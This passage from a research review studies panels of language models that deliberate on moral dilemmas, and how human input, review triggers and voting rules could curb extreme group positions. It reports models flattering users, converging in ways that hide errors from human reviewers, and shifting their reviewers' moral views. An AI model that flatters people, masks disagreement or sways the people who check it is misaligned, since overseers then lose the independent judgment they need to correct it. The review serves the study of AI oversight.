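A moderator could enforce the prompt's instructions, for example by keeping the discussion open until every objection has a reply. It would need to check the votes as well as the replies, because models may accept an objection in words without changing their verdict. In Flechtner's pilot with 60 discussions among models with assigned views, members came to agree more about which considerations mattered (a rise of 0.066) but not about which policies to prefer (−0.008). In the human assemblies on the same topics, agreement about policies rose more than agreement about considerations.

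How a moderator attributes opinions could matter too. In another of Wang and Koch's experiments, the prompt attributed a position GPT-4o had not preferred to different sources. GPT-4o adopted the position in 91% of cases when it was described as the model's own previous answer, 44% when it was described as the user's and 17% when it was described as another AI's. For GPT-5.4 the rates were 13%, 11% and 8%. If a moderator repeated each member's private first answer before every round, labelled as that member's own, members might therefore switch more slowly, at least in older models, whether their first answers were good or bad.

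*Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta-Debate, a method that chooses which model plays each role anew for every question. Each candidate model writes a sample contribution for each role, all the candidates score the samples, and the model with the highest-scoring sample gets the role. On 448 graduate-level science questions, a debate with an affirmative side, a negative side and a judge reached 59.2% accuracy with this method, compared with 54.2% when the best single model played every role.

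All their tasks have known answers, so the gain is not evidence of a similar gain on moral questions. In one example, a candidate for the negative side opened by agreeing with the affirmative side, whose answer was wrong. A designer who had simply assigned that model to dissent would have had no real dissenter. An audition can catch this failure in a moral debate too, but the quality of the objections is harder to score without an answer key. The candidates might give the highest marks to objections they already find acceptable, and the panel would then choose the dissenter least likely to challenge it.

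## Human input during the deliberation

A language model acting as a dissenter or moderator may share the blind spots of the panel it is supposed to correct. People are more likely to bring a different perspective. In the discussions Flechtner compared, human groups started with more varied views than the models and kept over 90% of that variety after talking.

Human input can take four main forms, which enter the protocol at different points:

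| Form | Where it enters | What it could correct | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person votes as a member | The first vote and every later one | Quick unanimity among models with the same leaning | Someone has to judge every dilemma |
| A person comments between rounds | After the models have read one another's reasons | A rule that no model has tested on a hard case | Someone has to read the debate and think of the case |
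| People rank or criticise drafts | Before the group's statement becomes final | A statement that ignores a minority's concern | Several people have to read and write about each question |
| The models see data on human judgments | With the dilemma, or between rounds | Wrong assumptions about what people think | Someone has to collect suitable data |

### A person with a vote

One extra vote at the end of a Groningen debate would rarely matter under majority rule, because the five models almost always finished unanimous. A person whose vote counts w times can defeat m models, with the other 5 − m on the person's side, only if

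w > 2m − 5.

The human vote has to count as more than one vote to overturn a three-to-two majority, more than three to overturn a four-to-one majority, and more than five to overturn a unanimous panel, at which point the person decides alone. Under a unanimity rule, a single human vote can block any decision, but the person needs the whole panel's agreement to pass one.

A human vote in the first ballot could do more, since a dissenting person would force a discussion of dilemmas on which the models all agree. The models agreed immediately in about 79 of the 175 species dilemmas, always to save the human, because Grok never voted otherwise. People save the human about four times in five. If a typical player joined the panel and voted to save the human at that same rate in these 79 dilemmas, about 16 of them would go to debate. The real number would probably be lower, because people are likely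 to save the human more often in dilemmas where all five models do.

Voting on all 1,000 dilemmas at one minute each would take a person almost 17 hours, so a practical system would have to choose which ones to send to someone. One person also can't represent the public. And a person who votes in every round may drift toward the models' views. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) investigates this influence by having people discuss dilemmas with a deontological or a utilitarian model.

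### How well people judge a debate between models

A human vote is more useful if people judge well after reading the models' arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this, from five experiments with 507 people. The questions were all factual and concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion. One was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then lost interest.

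Each participant chose one of two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, and answered again. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, so the researchers could test whether debates misled people as well as whether they corrected them.

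Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). About 21% switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. This is a real improvement, but it started from below the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 people, the margin of error on the final figure is about ten percentage points either way, so they may not have ended up much better than guessing.

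In another experiment, a single model argued for one statement and answered the participant's questions. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73. A person who joins a panel after it has converged is in a similar position, since nearly everything they read supports one answer. The program should therefore also show them the best case for the rejected answer.

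Carro and colleagues also grouped the answers of people who had read the same debate into panels of three. They formed the panels afterwards from existing data, so the members did not vote together. The debate raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 43.1% to 62.5%, and of a vote weighted by confidence from 45.8% to 65.3%. With 72 panels, the weighted vote was right in only two more than the plain majority vote. Roughly 59% of the people in the experiments that supplied the panels were right after the debate, and a majority of three independent people with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% observed.

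In a separate experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. If several people join a panel, it is probably best to collect their votes before they talk.

Most models did not benefit from judging the same debates. Of five commercial models with no assigned beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. But these models already knew most of the answers, and all five were still far more accurate than the human participants after the debates. The researchers also instructed half the judges to hold a false belief, which lowered accuracy to about 50%. Under this condition, GPT-4o gained 7 points from the debates and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, but the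 other three still didn't improve significantly. The contrast in the paper's title is therefore a little too strong, since some models do correct false beliefs.

In panels of three Claude copies, copies in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time when free to disagree and 54% of the time when the panel had to reach consensus. The consensus requirement also lowered the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%. This is another reason to be suspicious of the Groningen instruction to converge.

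None of these results shows that people would improve a panel's moral decisions. If 21% of readers switched one way on a moral dilemma and 4% the other way, a researcher would know which side had persuaded more people, but not whether those people were right to switch.

### One person in a room with two models

Carro and colleagues also tested a hybrid protocol with 105 people. After reading the debate, each person chatted with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, without being told what they were talking to. The researchers assigned each model one of the two statements to argue for and generated the models' opening arguments in advance. Each person had three turns of at most 50 words.

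The number of people with the right answer rose from 53 (50.5%) at the start to 57 (54.3%) after the debate and 60 (57.1%) after the chat. During the chat, nine people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and six did the reverse. Neither increase in correct answers was statistically significant, though people's average confidence rose from 63 to 76 over the whole procedure.

In the chat, the models lost most of the accuracy they had gained during the debate. Models with a true general belief rose from 84% to 99% in the debate, then fell to 88% in the chat. Those with a false belief rose from 22% to 33%, then fell to 24%. Including a person in the chat evidently did not prevent the loss, although the experiment had no matching chat without a person.

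Apart from the factual questions, this protocol differs from the Groningen one in how often the models agree. The two models disagreed in about two thirds of the rooms, so a majority vote would usually have left the decision to the person. A person who joined a Groningen panel near the end would usually face five models that all agreed. An experiment in which both models agreed would be a closer test of whether a person can resist a united group or persuade it.

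### A comment that tests the rule

A person can also influence a panel without voting, by giving it something new to consider. One of Wang and Koch's prompts shows what such a comment might look like. A model had slightly favored giving a hospital bed to a single young adult instead of a middle-aged parent of three. The prompt restated the model's answer, added "feedback" objecting that this "narrow utilitarian calculus" overlooks the harm of orphaning a family, and asked for a final choice.

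That comment argues for the other option. When a panel has adopted an absolute rule, a more useful comment may be a case that the rule handles badly. Here is an invented example:

1. A car can stay on course and kill a woman crossing on red, or swerve and kill three dogs crossing on green. Four models vote to save the woman. The fifth votes to save the dogs because the woman is breaking the law.
2. After one round, all five vote to save her and give the same reason: "Always save humans, whatever else differs."
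3. Before accepting the vote, the program shows a person the rule and the arguments on both sides.
4. The person writes: "Suppose the car would only bruise the woman, but swerving would still kill the dogs. Should it swerve?"
5. Each model answers privately, and then proposes a rule that covers both cases.

The models could accept that the car should kill three dogs to prevent a bruise. More likely, they would narrow the rule to something like "Save a human from death or serious injury before saving an animal." The comment would then have succeeded, because the panel would have dropped its absolute rule and would have a reason for the change.

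However, the panel would still vote to save the woman in the original dilemma, and it would not change its vote in any other Moral Machine dilemma, because every accident in that test is fatal. Its AMCE on species would remain 1. An experimenter who looked only at AMCEs would conclude that the comment had no effect, so the experiment should also record the rules that the models state.

The case a person raises can change the AMCE only if it can occur in the test. Suppose the person argues instead that someone who crosses on red has accepted a risk that the dogs have not, and the panel adds an exception for people crossing illegally in front of animals crossing legally. If the exception covers 15 of 100 species dilemmas and the models apply it every time, they save the human in 85 and the AMCE falls to 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. If they apply it only in the discussion where the person raised it,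 they save the human in 99 and the AMCE is 0.98. The new rule has the larger effect only if it is added to the instructions for later dilemmas.

An AMCE of 0.70 would be closer to people's 0.585, but that alone wouldn't show that the panel makes the same exceptions as people, because the players may save animals in different cases.

The models might also accept a bad objection because a person made it. GPT-4o, for example, adopted a position much more readily when Wang and Koch attributed it to the user than when they attributed it to another AI. The program can reduce this risk by not telling the models who supplied the case. A model might also have thought of the bruise itself, in which case the panel doesn't need a person for this job.

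Commenting takes a person less time than voting on every dilemma, but reading the debates is still a lot of work. A two-round Groningen debate contains about fifteen messages, and the models held 636 debates.

### Students and ethical theories in one discussion

Two systems already let people join a discussion among models as it happens. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) put 45 engineering and science students into 15 groups of three. Three GPT-4o participants, representing care ethics, deontology and pragmatic ethics, joined each group, and another model moderated. The students played the engineers of a contact lens that records everything its wearer sees. Together with the models, they listed the people the lens might affect, wrote imaginary reviews from those people's standpoints, identified problems and proposed solutions.

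Mixing people and models required practical changes. In trials, people disliked the models suddenly posting a lot of text, so the researchers slowed the models to reading speed and limited their messages to 150 characters. The moderator let everyone raise a hand and then chose the speaking order at random.

Students rated their awareness of ethical issues and their reasoning about consequences before and after the session, and both ratings rose substantially (effect sizes of 1.43 and 1.28). All 45 students used the system, so an hour of discussion without any models might have raised the ratings just as much. Students may also have rated themselves higher after an ethics session because they knew its purpose.

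The interviews are more informative about roles. One student kept wondering whether the care ethicist would be satisfied with a solution, which is the kind of influence a standing advocate should have. But students complained that the models accepted almost everything they said unless it flatly denied an ethical value, and they rated their human peers higher on contribution, diversity and influence. If models in a deliberation are this agreeable, a person could easily talk them out of an extreme position or into one.

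*ArgsBase* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026), from another team at Groningen, is closer to the proposal for human feedback. It makes the user the third member of a discussion with two models. A moderator model gives the user a turn at least once every three turns, and a fourth model keeps a running list of agreements, open questions and arguments. That list would save time for someone looking for an untested rule. All 12 people in a trial said the system helped them consider several perspectives. The trial collected opinions about the software and did not measure whether the people's or models' positions became more or less extreme.

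### Ranking and criticising drafts

The Habermas Machine provides much larger experiments on human input, but in a setting where models serve a group of people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. A typical group of five worked through each question as follows:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
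2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice rule combines the predictions to select the best ones.
4. The people rank the selected drafts, and each privately criticises the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements from the criticisms. The people rank these too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

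The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. The main experiments compared the following:

| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's statement and a human mediator's | 439 | People preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
| The revised statement and the original | 1,692 in 349 groups | People preferred the revised one 64% to 68% of the time |
| Revisions made with and without seeing the criticisms | 245 in 50 groups | People ranked those made with the criticisms higher |
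| Agreement within groups before and after | The same 1,692 | Rose by 6 to 9 points |
| Agreement after people only read one another's opinions | 372 in 75 groups | No significant change |

The human mediators were other participants who had some training and a bonus for good statements, but they were not professionals. Beating them 56% to 44% is a modest success. The agreement measure is the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The share of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

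The experiment with 245 people is the most relevant to a panel of models, because it isolates the effect of the criticisms. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the system used them for only some of the revised statements, and people preferred those. Criticism also increased the weight of minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

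The participants' own views, however, tended to move the other way. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority side in 20% to 26%, and people's ratings shifted toward the majority's position overall. This is extremization in the weak sense if the group's average already leaned that way. The system's statements can stay balanced even when the members' views become more one-sided. Software that placed each text on a scale between agreement and disagreement put 96% of the statements within the range of the members' opinions.

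In their own replication with a representative sample of 200 people, Tessler and colleagues found similar gains in endorsement and agreement. Criticism so far is mostly about the system's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

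The objection about consensus especially matters for extremization, because a system that maximises agreement could make an already too uniform panel even more uniform. The voting rule can be changed, though. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the developers describe an earlier version that could choose the statement best for the most dissatisfied member instead of weighting all members equally.

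If the Groningen set-up used this method, the models would debate a dilemma and draft several versions of their rule, from absolute to heavily qualified. People would then rank the drafts and criticise the winner. Five people spending 15 minutes on each of 1,000 dilemmas would need 1,250 hours in total. If they instead reviewed one general rule for each of the six contrasts, they would need 7.5 hours. Faster models would not reduce these figures much. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

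### Showing the models what people think

Existing data on human judgments costs much less per dilemma. Carro and colleagues cite Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), who found that seeing the median human forecast made models 17% to 28% more accurate at forecasting real events.

In a moral dilemma with two options, the same approach could make a panel's choices less like people's. Suppose the program tells five models that people save the human over the animal 79% of the time. If the models follow the majority in every dilemma, the panel will always save the human. Its AMCE will be 1, further from people's 0.585 than the Groningen panel's was after its debates. The average shows how often people make exceptions, but not in which dilemmas, and the models would need both to match people's choices.

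More specific data would avoid this problem. The program could report what people chose when the human was crossing on red and the animals on green, or show the reasons people gave for saving the animals. For ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, it could give the models the whole spread, which would show whether people mostly hold moderate views or are split between the two ends.

The experimenter also can't use the same figures to inform the models and to score them. If the models see the human baseline, they may score close to it only because they copied it. A fairer test would show them people's choices on some attributes, such as age and fitness, and measure their distance from the human baseline on the others.

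### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare how extreme a panel's moral position becomes with and without human input. Todorov et al. and Keshmirian et al. measured moral shifts, but only in groups made up entirely of models. Carro et al. had people and models deliberate together, but on factual questions.

An experimenter could run this comparison by taking debates in which all five models have just agreed on an absolute rule and trying four endings for each: stop there, run another round with no new input, add a case written by a person, or add a case written by a model. The two cases should be about the same length and carry the same anonymous label. Afterwards, each model would state its rule and vote privately on a set of new dilemmas.

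The round with no new input is needed because models may change their positions just by continuing to talk. Comparing human-written cases with model-written cases tests whether counterexamples work better when they come from people. If both kinds worked equally well, a panel could generate its own counterexamples, and people could focus on deciding which revised rules they are willing to accept.

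## When to call in a human, and how independent the human stays

Nobody can read every debate a panel of models holds, so a protocol that includes people needs a trigger, a rule that picks out the dilemmas a person should judge. The obvious trigger is disagreement among the models. A three-to-two split suggests that the dilemma is hard or that some models misread it, and either is a good reason to ask a person. But agreement is reassuring only if the models reached the same answer separately, before they talked.

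### Agreement before and after discussion

Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, measured how much consultation between models weakens this trigger. In their protocol, three copies of a model act as medical specialists, analyse a question separately and vote. Another call to the model summarises the analyses in a short report. Each copy reads the report and votes again, and a last call picks the final answer. They tested three models on 1,272 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 2,000 from a Vietnamese benchmark.

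Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer drew less agreement than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A coin toss would score 50. Agreement scored 62 to 69 before the copies read the report and 54 to 57 afterwards. The table converts the percentages for one model, Qwen3-32B, into counts per 1,000 US exam questions.

| | First votes | Votes after the report |
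|---|---|---|
| Questions with a split vote | 188 | 32 |
| Wrong answers in total | 159 | 167 |
| Wrong answers among the splits | 77 | 17 |
| Wrong answers with unanimous support | 82 | 150 |

A doctor who reviewed every question with a split vote would see almost half the errors using the first votes, but only a tenth using the later ones. This is partly because far fewer questions have split votes in the later rounds. When the doctor reviewed 20% of questions in both cases, the error rate among the unreviewed questions was 10.2% using the first votes and 15.5% using the later ones, compared with 16.7% if the doctor reviewed nothing.

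The copies could have converged without this loss. When one copy disagreed with the other two, it switched to their answer in 59% to 72% of cases when it had been right, and in 63% to 78% when it had been wrong. In a simulation where only the wrong copies switched, agreement still scored 61 to 68. The score for three different models also fell, from 68 to 57.

### A trigger with a guarantee

A vote count also ignores how sure the models are. Five models that each give an answer 60% look the same as five that each give it 99%. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, use the stated probabilities instead, with a statistical method known as conformal prediction:

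1. Three models from different developers debate a multiple-choice question, and each states a probability for every answer.
2. The program averages these, which gives each answer y a pooled probability P(y).
3. Beforehand, the program has run the same debates on n calibration questions with known answers and scored each one as s = 1 − P(correct answer). It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off q. Here α is the error rate that the designer will tolerate.
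4. For a new question, the program keeps every answer with P(y) ≥ 1 − q. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none does, a person reviews the whole question.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.05, q is the 95th lowest score. If q is 0.8, the program keeps every answer with a pooled probability of at least 0.2. If three answers have probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the system acts alone. If they have 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, a person receives the first two.

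The method guarantees that the kept answers include the correct one with probability at least 1 − α, even if the models are badly overconfident, because the cut-off adjusts. On engineering questions, an answer needed a pooled probability of 2.5% to be kept before the discussion and only 0.5% at the end, presumably because the debates had more often pushed the correct answer's probability close to zero. But the guarantee is an average over all questions, so accuracy may be lower on the questions where the system acts alone. It also requires the new questions to be exchangeable with the calibration ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order.

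The panel agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 test questions. The method flagged 81.9% of these for human review, along with 31.9% of the 3,434 unanimous right answers, or about 2.3 false alarms for every error caught. A much simpler rule, which flags any question whose top answer has a pooled probability below 95%, caught 79.4% of the wrong answers and flagged 26.8% of the right ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantages of their method are the guarantee and the list of remaining candidates. The list is of little use in a dilemma with two options, where the method amounts to a cut-off on the panel's confidence.

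### Calibrating on questions without right answers

The larger difficulty is that calibration needs correct answers. People's choices could stand in for them, but people disagree.

Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, faced this problem with skin conditions, on which dermatologists often differ. Calibration usually treats the majority diagnosis as correct, so the guarantee applies only to the majority's view. When they calibrated for 72% coverage this way, the kept answers covered the experts' actual range of opinion about ten percentage points less often. They instead draw several labels per case at random, in proportion to the experts' opinions. The guarantee is then weaker, because several labels for one case are not exchangeable. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives it as 1 − 2α instead of 1 − α.

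Applied to the car dilemmas, the two kinds of label lead to opposite results. Suppose 80% of people would save the human in every species dilemma. With majority labels, the correct answer is always the human, so a panel that confidently saves every human passes calibration and never calls anyone. With sampled labels, one in five says to save the animals. If the program keeps both options in a share f of dilemmas and only the human in the rest, the chance that it has kept a random person's choice is

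f + 0.8(1 − f).

This reaches 95% only if f is at least 0.75, meaning at least three-quarters of the dilemmas go to a person. The designer in effect decides how much a minority view counts by choosing the labels.

Calibrating on whether people are divided about a dilemma might work better, because a survey can measure that. The models would predict whether people are divided, and the program would call a person when it could not rule out a division. This is untested, and the guarantee would still fail if real accidents differed from the generated ones.

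### When all the models agree at once

The medical results suggest using the private first votes to decide when to call in a human. In the Groningen experiment, 636 of the 1,000 dilemmas had a split first vote, but only 53 were still split at the end. The 636 dilemmas had 933 minority votes in total, which implies 297 three-to-two splits and 339 four-to-one splits. Someone who could not review all 636 could review just the 297 closest votes, which would take about five hours at a minute each.

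However, this trigger calls in a human on the wrong dilemmas for preventing extremization. It would do so on 79% of the dilemmas about age but only 37% of those about number of lives, where the group came close to an absolute rule. A measure of disagreement between votes can't flag a dilemma on which all five models agree immediately. A cut-off on confidence would help only if the models agreed with low confidence.

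Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, found that 13.4% of unanimous votes on one medical benchmark were wrong. Their system, ProbeGuard, checks whether the reasons behind a unanimous vote fit together, then retrieves evidence against the answer and measures whether the consensus holds. This raised the AUROC on unanimous votes from chance to about 70. In a moral debate, the program could present a counterexample instead of evidence. If the consensus broke down, it would be worth showing to a person, though the models might just be easily swayed.

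More variety among the models also helps a little. In the Vietnamese test, three different models unanimously chose a wrong answer in their first votes on 5.4% of questions, compared with 14.6% for three copies of one model. But the Groningen panel already had five different models.

A more suitable trigger would be based on many dilemmas together, since a single two-option dilemma can't reveal an extreme preference. People save the human about 79% of the time. A panel that made exceptions equally often, and at random, would have about a 0.9% chance (0.79²⁰) of saving the human in 20 species dilemmas in a row. After such a run, the program could show a person the rule that the models seem to be following. It would also help to show the person a few unanimous dilemmas chosen at random, because they could reveal problems that nobody had thought to write a trigger for.

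### How far models move the people who check them

Calling in a person is useful only if that person can still disagree with the models. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* provides the most direct evidence on this. Its two experiments used versions of GPT-4o instructed to reason as a deontologist or a utilitarian.

Participants judged 20 dilemmas about harmful acts, half of which did more good than harm. Let R₁ be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the act does more good, and R₂ the share when it doesn't. The standard formulas for separating the two inclinations are

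U = R₂ − R₁ and D = R₁ / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects 50% of the beneficial acts and 90% of the others has a utilitarian score U of 0.4 and a deontological score D of 0.83.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with their assigned model, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again. The discussions were short, averaging about 2.5 exchanges per dilemma. The table gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

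| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological inclination, higher with the deontological model | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian inclination, higher with the utilitarian model | No significant difference | 0.98 | 0.73 |

A difference of 0.90 standard deviations puts the average member of one group above roughly 82% of the other. The researchers conclude that people had internalized the principles. That conclusion may be too strong, since the follow-up used the same dilemmas and people could have remembered their earlier answers.

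Unlike this experiment, the second one included a group without a model. Among 274 Americans, those who talked with the deontological model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination than people who judged alone, and 0.75 lower on utilitarian inclination. The utilitarian model raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67. The researchers also estimated that the stronger deontological inclination reduced people's willingness to vote for each of 11 new policies, from abortion rights to the death penalty, by 0.22 to 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian model had no such effect.

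These models argued for one theory on purpose, whereas a panel can show its reviewer both sides. But a panel that has settled on "always save humans" may be nearly as one-sided. Someone who reviews hundreds of its debates could gradually adopt its outlook, so a long-running system should rotate its reviewers or retest them on dilemmas the panel has never discussed.

### Several models that agree

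A united panel might influence people more than a single model does. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had people predict a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. People answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o, and each was right 70% of the time. The table shows how often people who disagreed with the majority of five advisers switched to its answer.

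| Advisers in the majority | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, but it also led people to make mistakes. When all three advisers gave the same wrong answer, people who had started with the right one kept it in 21% to 42% of cases, compared with 60% to 75% when one adviser dissented. The experimenters didn't assign unanimity at random, so the two sets of cases may differ in other ways. Still, assigning a model to dissent might help human reviewers keep a right answer, even if it changed no model's vote.

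On social issues, which have no right answer, *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) reports that 18% of people said one agent had changed their opinion somewhat, compared with 29% for three agents and 37% for five. Each group of participants had only about 30 people. Measured opinions changed significantly only when the agents agreed with the participant. A panel of agents may therefore be more likely to strengthen a reviewer's existing view than to reverse it.

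Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested 165 people on moral dilemmas, but with a single simulated AI. They report that an AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as six actors who all agreed, and more than an AI that gave no reasons. Their index of conformity is hard to interpret, and they did not test these groups against the people who judged alone. The share of spoken answers that differed from what the person wrote down privately is simpler and more informative. It was 56% with the actors and only 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons. People evidently felt little need to hide their views from a machine, so what a reviewer tells a panel may at least be sincere.

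The way a program presents the debate could also influence the human's judgment. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which watching a robot persuade another agent changed people's preferences more than direct persuasion did. A transcript in which Qwen switches to the position of four other models might have a similar effect. Labelling the speakers as AI could weaken that effect, since *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that people resist adopting expressions they believe came from an AI. However, that resistance would apply to good arguments too.

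### Asking before and after

A person who judges the dilemma before seeing the debate gives an independent opinion, but it leaves out any argument they haven't thought of. If they judge only after seeing the debate, they may already have dropped many of their objections. For example, if a reviewer would independently object to 20 of 100 unanimous decisions, but switched as often as people did with five unanimous advisers on the dating task, only 7 objections would remain.

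The protocol should therefore ask for the human's answer both before and after they read the models' arguments, and keep both answers. The first answer can serve as the trigger, because the models' own votes cannot supply an independent objection to a unanimous panel. Comparing the two answers shows whether the arguments changed the human's position. Answering first doesn't prevent such a change, since Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did so and still switched.

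When a person changes their answer, the reason may still be unclear. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale may have reconsidered, grown tired or deferred to an authority. They also object to treating a more moderate rating as a success in itself. The program could ask which argument changed the person's mind, then present a new dilemma where the same argument applies. Someone who accepted the argument should use it there too.

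### Models that give way to the person

A panel can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting whatever the reviewer says. In earlier experiments, GPT-4o adopted a user's view more readily than another AI's, and students complained that models agreed with almost everything. *Who Has The Final Say?* (2025) tests GPT-4o against unanimous opposition from eight others and against a single partner. A reviewer is also a single partner, but the models may treat the reviewer as having authority over them.

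To test whether a panel responds to a human reviewer's arguments or to the reviewer's status, an experimenter could give two identical panels opposite objections, one deliberately weak, and attribute both to a person. If both panels moved equally far toward their reviewer, status would explain the change better than the arguments would. Repeating the test without saying who wrote the objections would show how much the attribution contributes. Without such a test, a drop in extremity after human feedback might only mean that the reviewer happened to be moderate.

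### Which people to ask

If the models do defer to a human, the outcome depends largely on who reviews the case. Suppose 20% of the public would save the animals in some dilemma. A reviewer chosen at random has an 80% chance of not holding that view, and a random group of five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of including no one who holds it. It takes a group of 14 to bring that chance below 5%.

Selecting reviewers at random works badly for small groups with a lot at stake. If wheelchair users make up 2% of a population, a random sample of 50 people has a 36% chance of including none, so a designer who wants their view must invite them deliberately. Even then, a majority vote among the reviewers would discard that view. Recording the spread of answers and the reasons for them would keep it available to the models.

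The people in these experiments are also a narrow selection. Tsuchiya and Baba recruited Japanese crowd workers, Venerina and colleagues worked with Russians, and the experiments with morally programmed models used paid volunteers from an online platform. Even the Moral Machine's 2.3 million players were self-selected, because they chose to play an online game about car crashes.

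## Voting rules and mixed groups of models as alternatives

Someone has to write and test each role, and human input takes people's time. Both are worth the effort only if they prevent extremization better than simpler changes to the deliberation protocol. A designer could change the decision rule, put different models on the panel, or limit which messages each model receives and when.

### One set of ratings, several answers

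Suppose five models rate a harmful act at 2, 4, 6, 7 and 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is completely acceptable. Even if no model changes its rating, the group's answer depends on the decision rule:

| Decision rule | Group's answer | Distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Most common rating | 7 | 3 |
| Median (the middle rating) | 6 | 2 |
| Mean | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Majority vote on "acceptable or not" | Acceptable | No degree given |
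| Reported spread | One against, one neutral, three in favour | No single figure |

The average starting position is 1.2 points from neutral. The median and the most common rating therefore produce extremization in the weak sense before any discussion, and the mean cannot. The order can reverse for other ratings, such as 4, 4, 4, 7 and 7, where the mean is again 5.2 but the median and the most common rating are both neutral. A single member can also move the mean more easily than the median. If the model at 2 in the first group moved to 1, the mean would fall to 5.0 and the median would stay at 6.

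A dilemma with two options has no middle answer, and majority voting makes preferences more extreme, as the earlier five-voter example showed. A program could instead draw one of the five first votes at random. Over many dilemmas, the Groningen panel's AMCE on species would then be about 0.615, compared with 0.953 after the debates, and the panel's distance from the human baseline would be about 0.209 instead of 0.315. But a careless vote could decide the outcome, and two identical accidents could end differently, which would be hard to defend in a real car.

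Reporting the spread of views avoids this problem when nobody needs an immediate decision. The program has to collect the models' views before the discussion, because after a Groningen debate the count would nearly always be five to zero. Even an early report may understate how much people disagree, since the models in Flechtner's discussions started with views that varied much less than people's.

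### Voting instead of consensus

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* reports that 20.6% of the systems it surveyed debate until every member gives the same answer. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg and colleagues compared three consensus rules with four voting rules on questions with known answers. With Llama 3 8B, a small model, voting scored 13.2 points higher than consensus on reasoning tests but 2.8 points lower on knowledge tests.

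Two thirds of the gain on reasoning came from a set of murder mysteries, where the small model had failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules. The 70-billion-parameter version did follow it, and the two advantages shrank to 4.4 and 0.7 points. (These averages leave out approval voting. On one test it left 59% of discussions undecided, because the models approved too many of the answers.)

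The comparison between voting and consensus also varied how long the models talked. Under the voting rules, they had to talk for three rounds before they voted, while under the consensus rules they could stop as soon as enough of them agreed. Discussions averaged 3.38 rounds with voting and 1.42 with consensus. Kaesberg and colleagues varied the length of discussion before a vote on only one test, and longer discussion slightly lowered accuracy there, so voting might do even better without the compulsory rounds.

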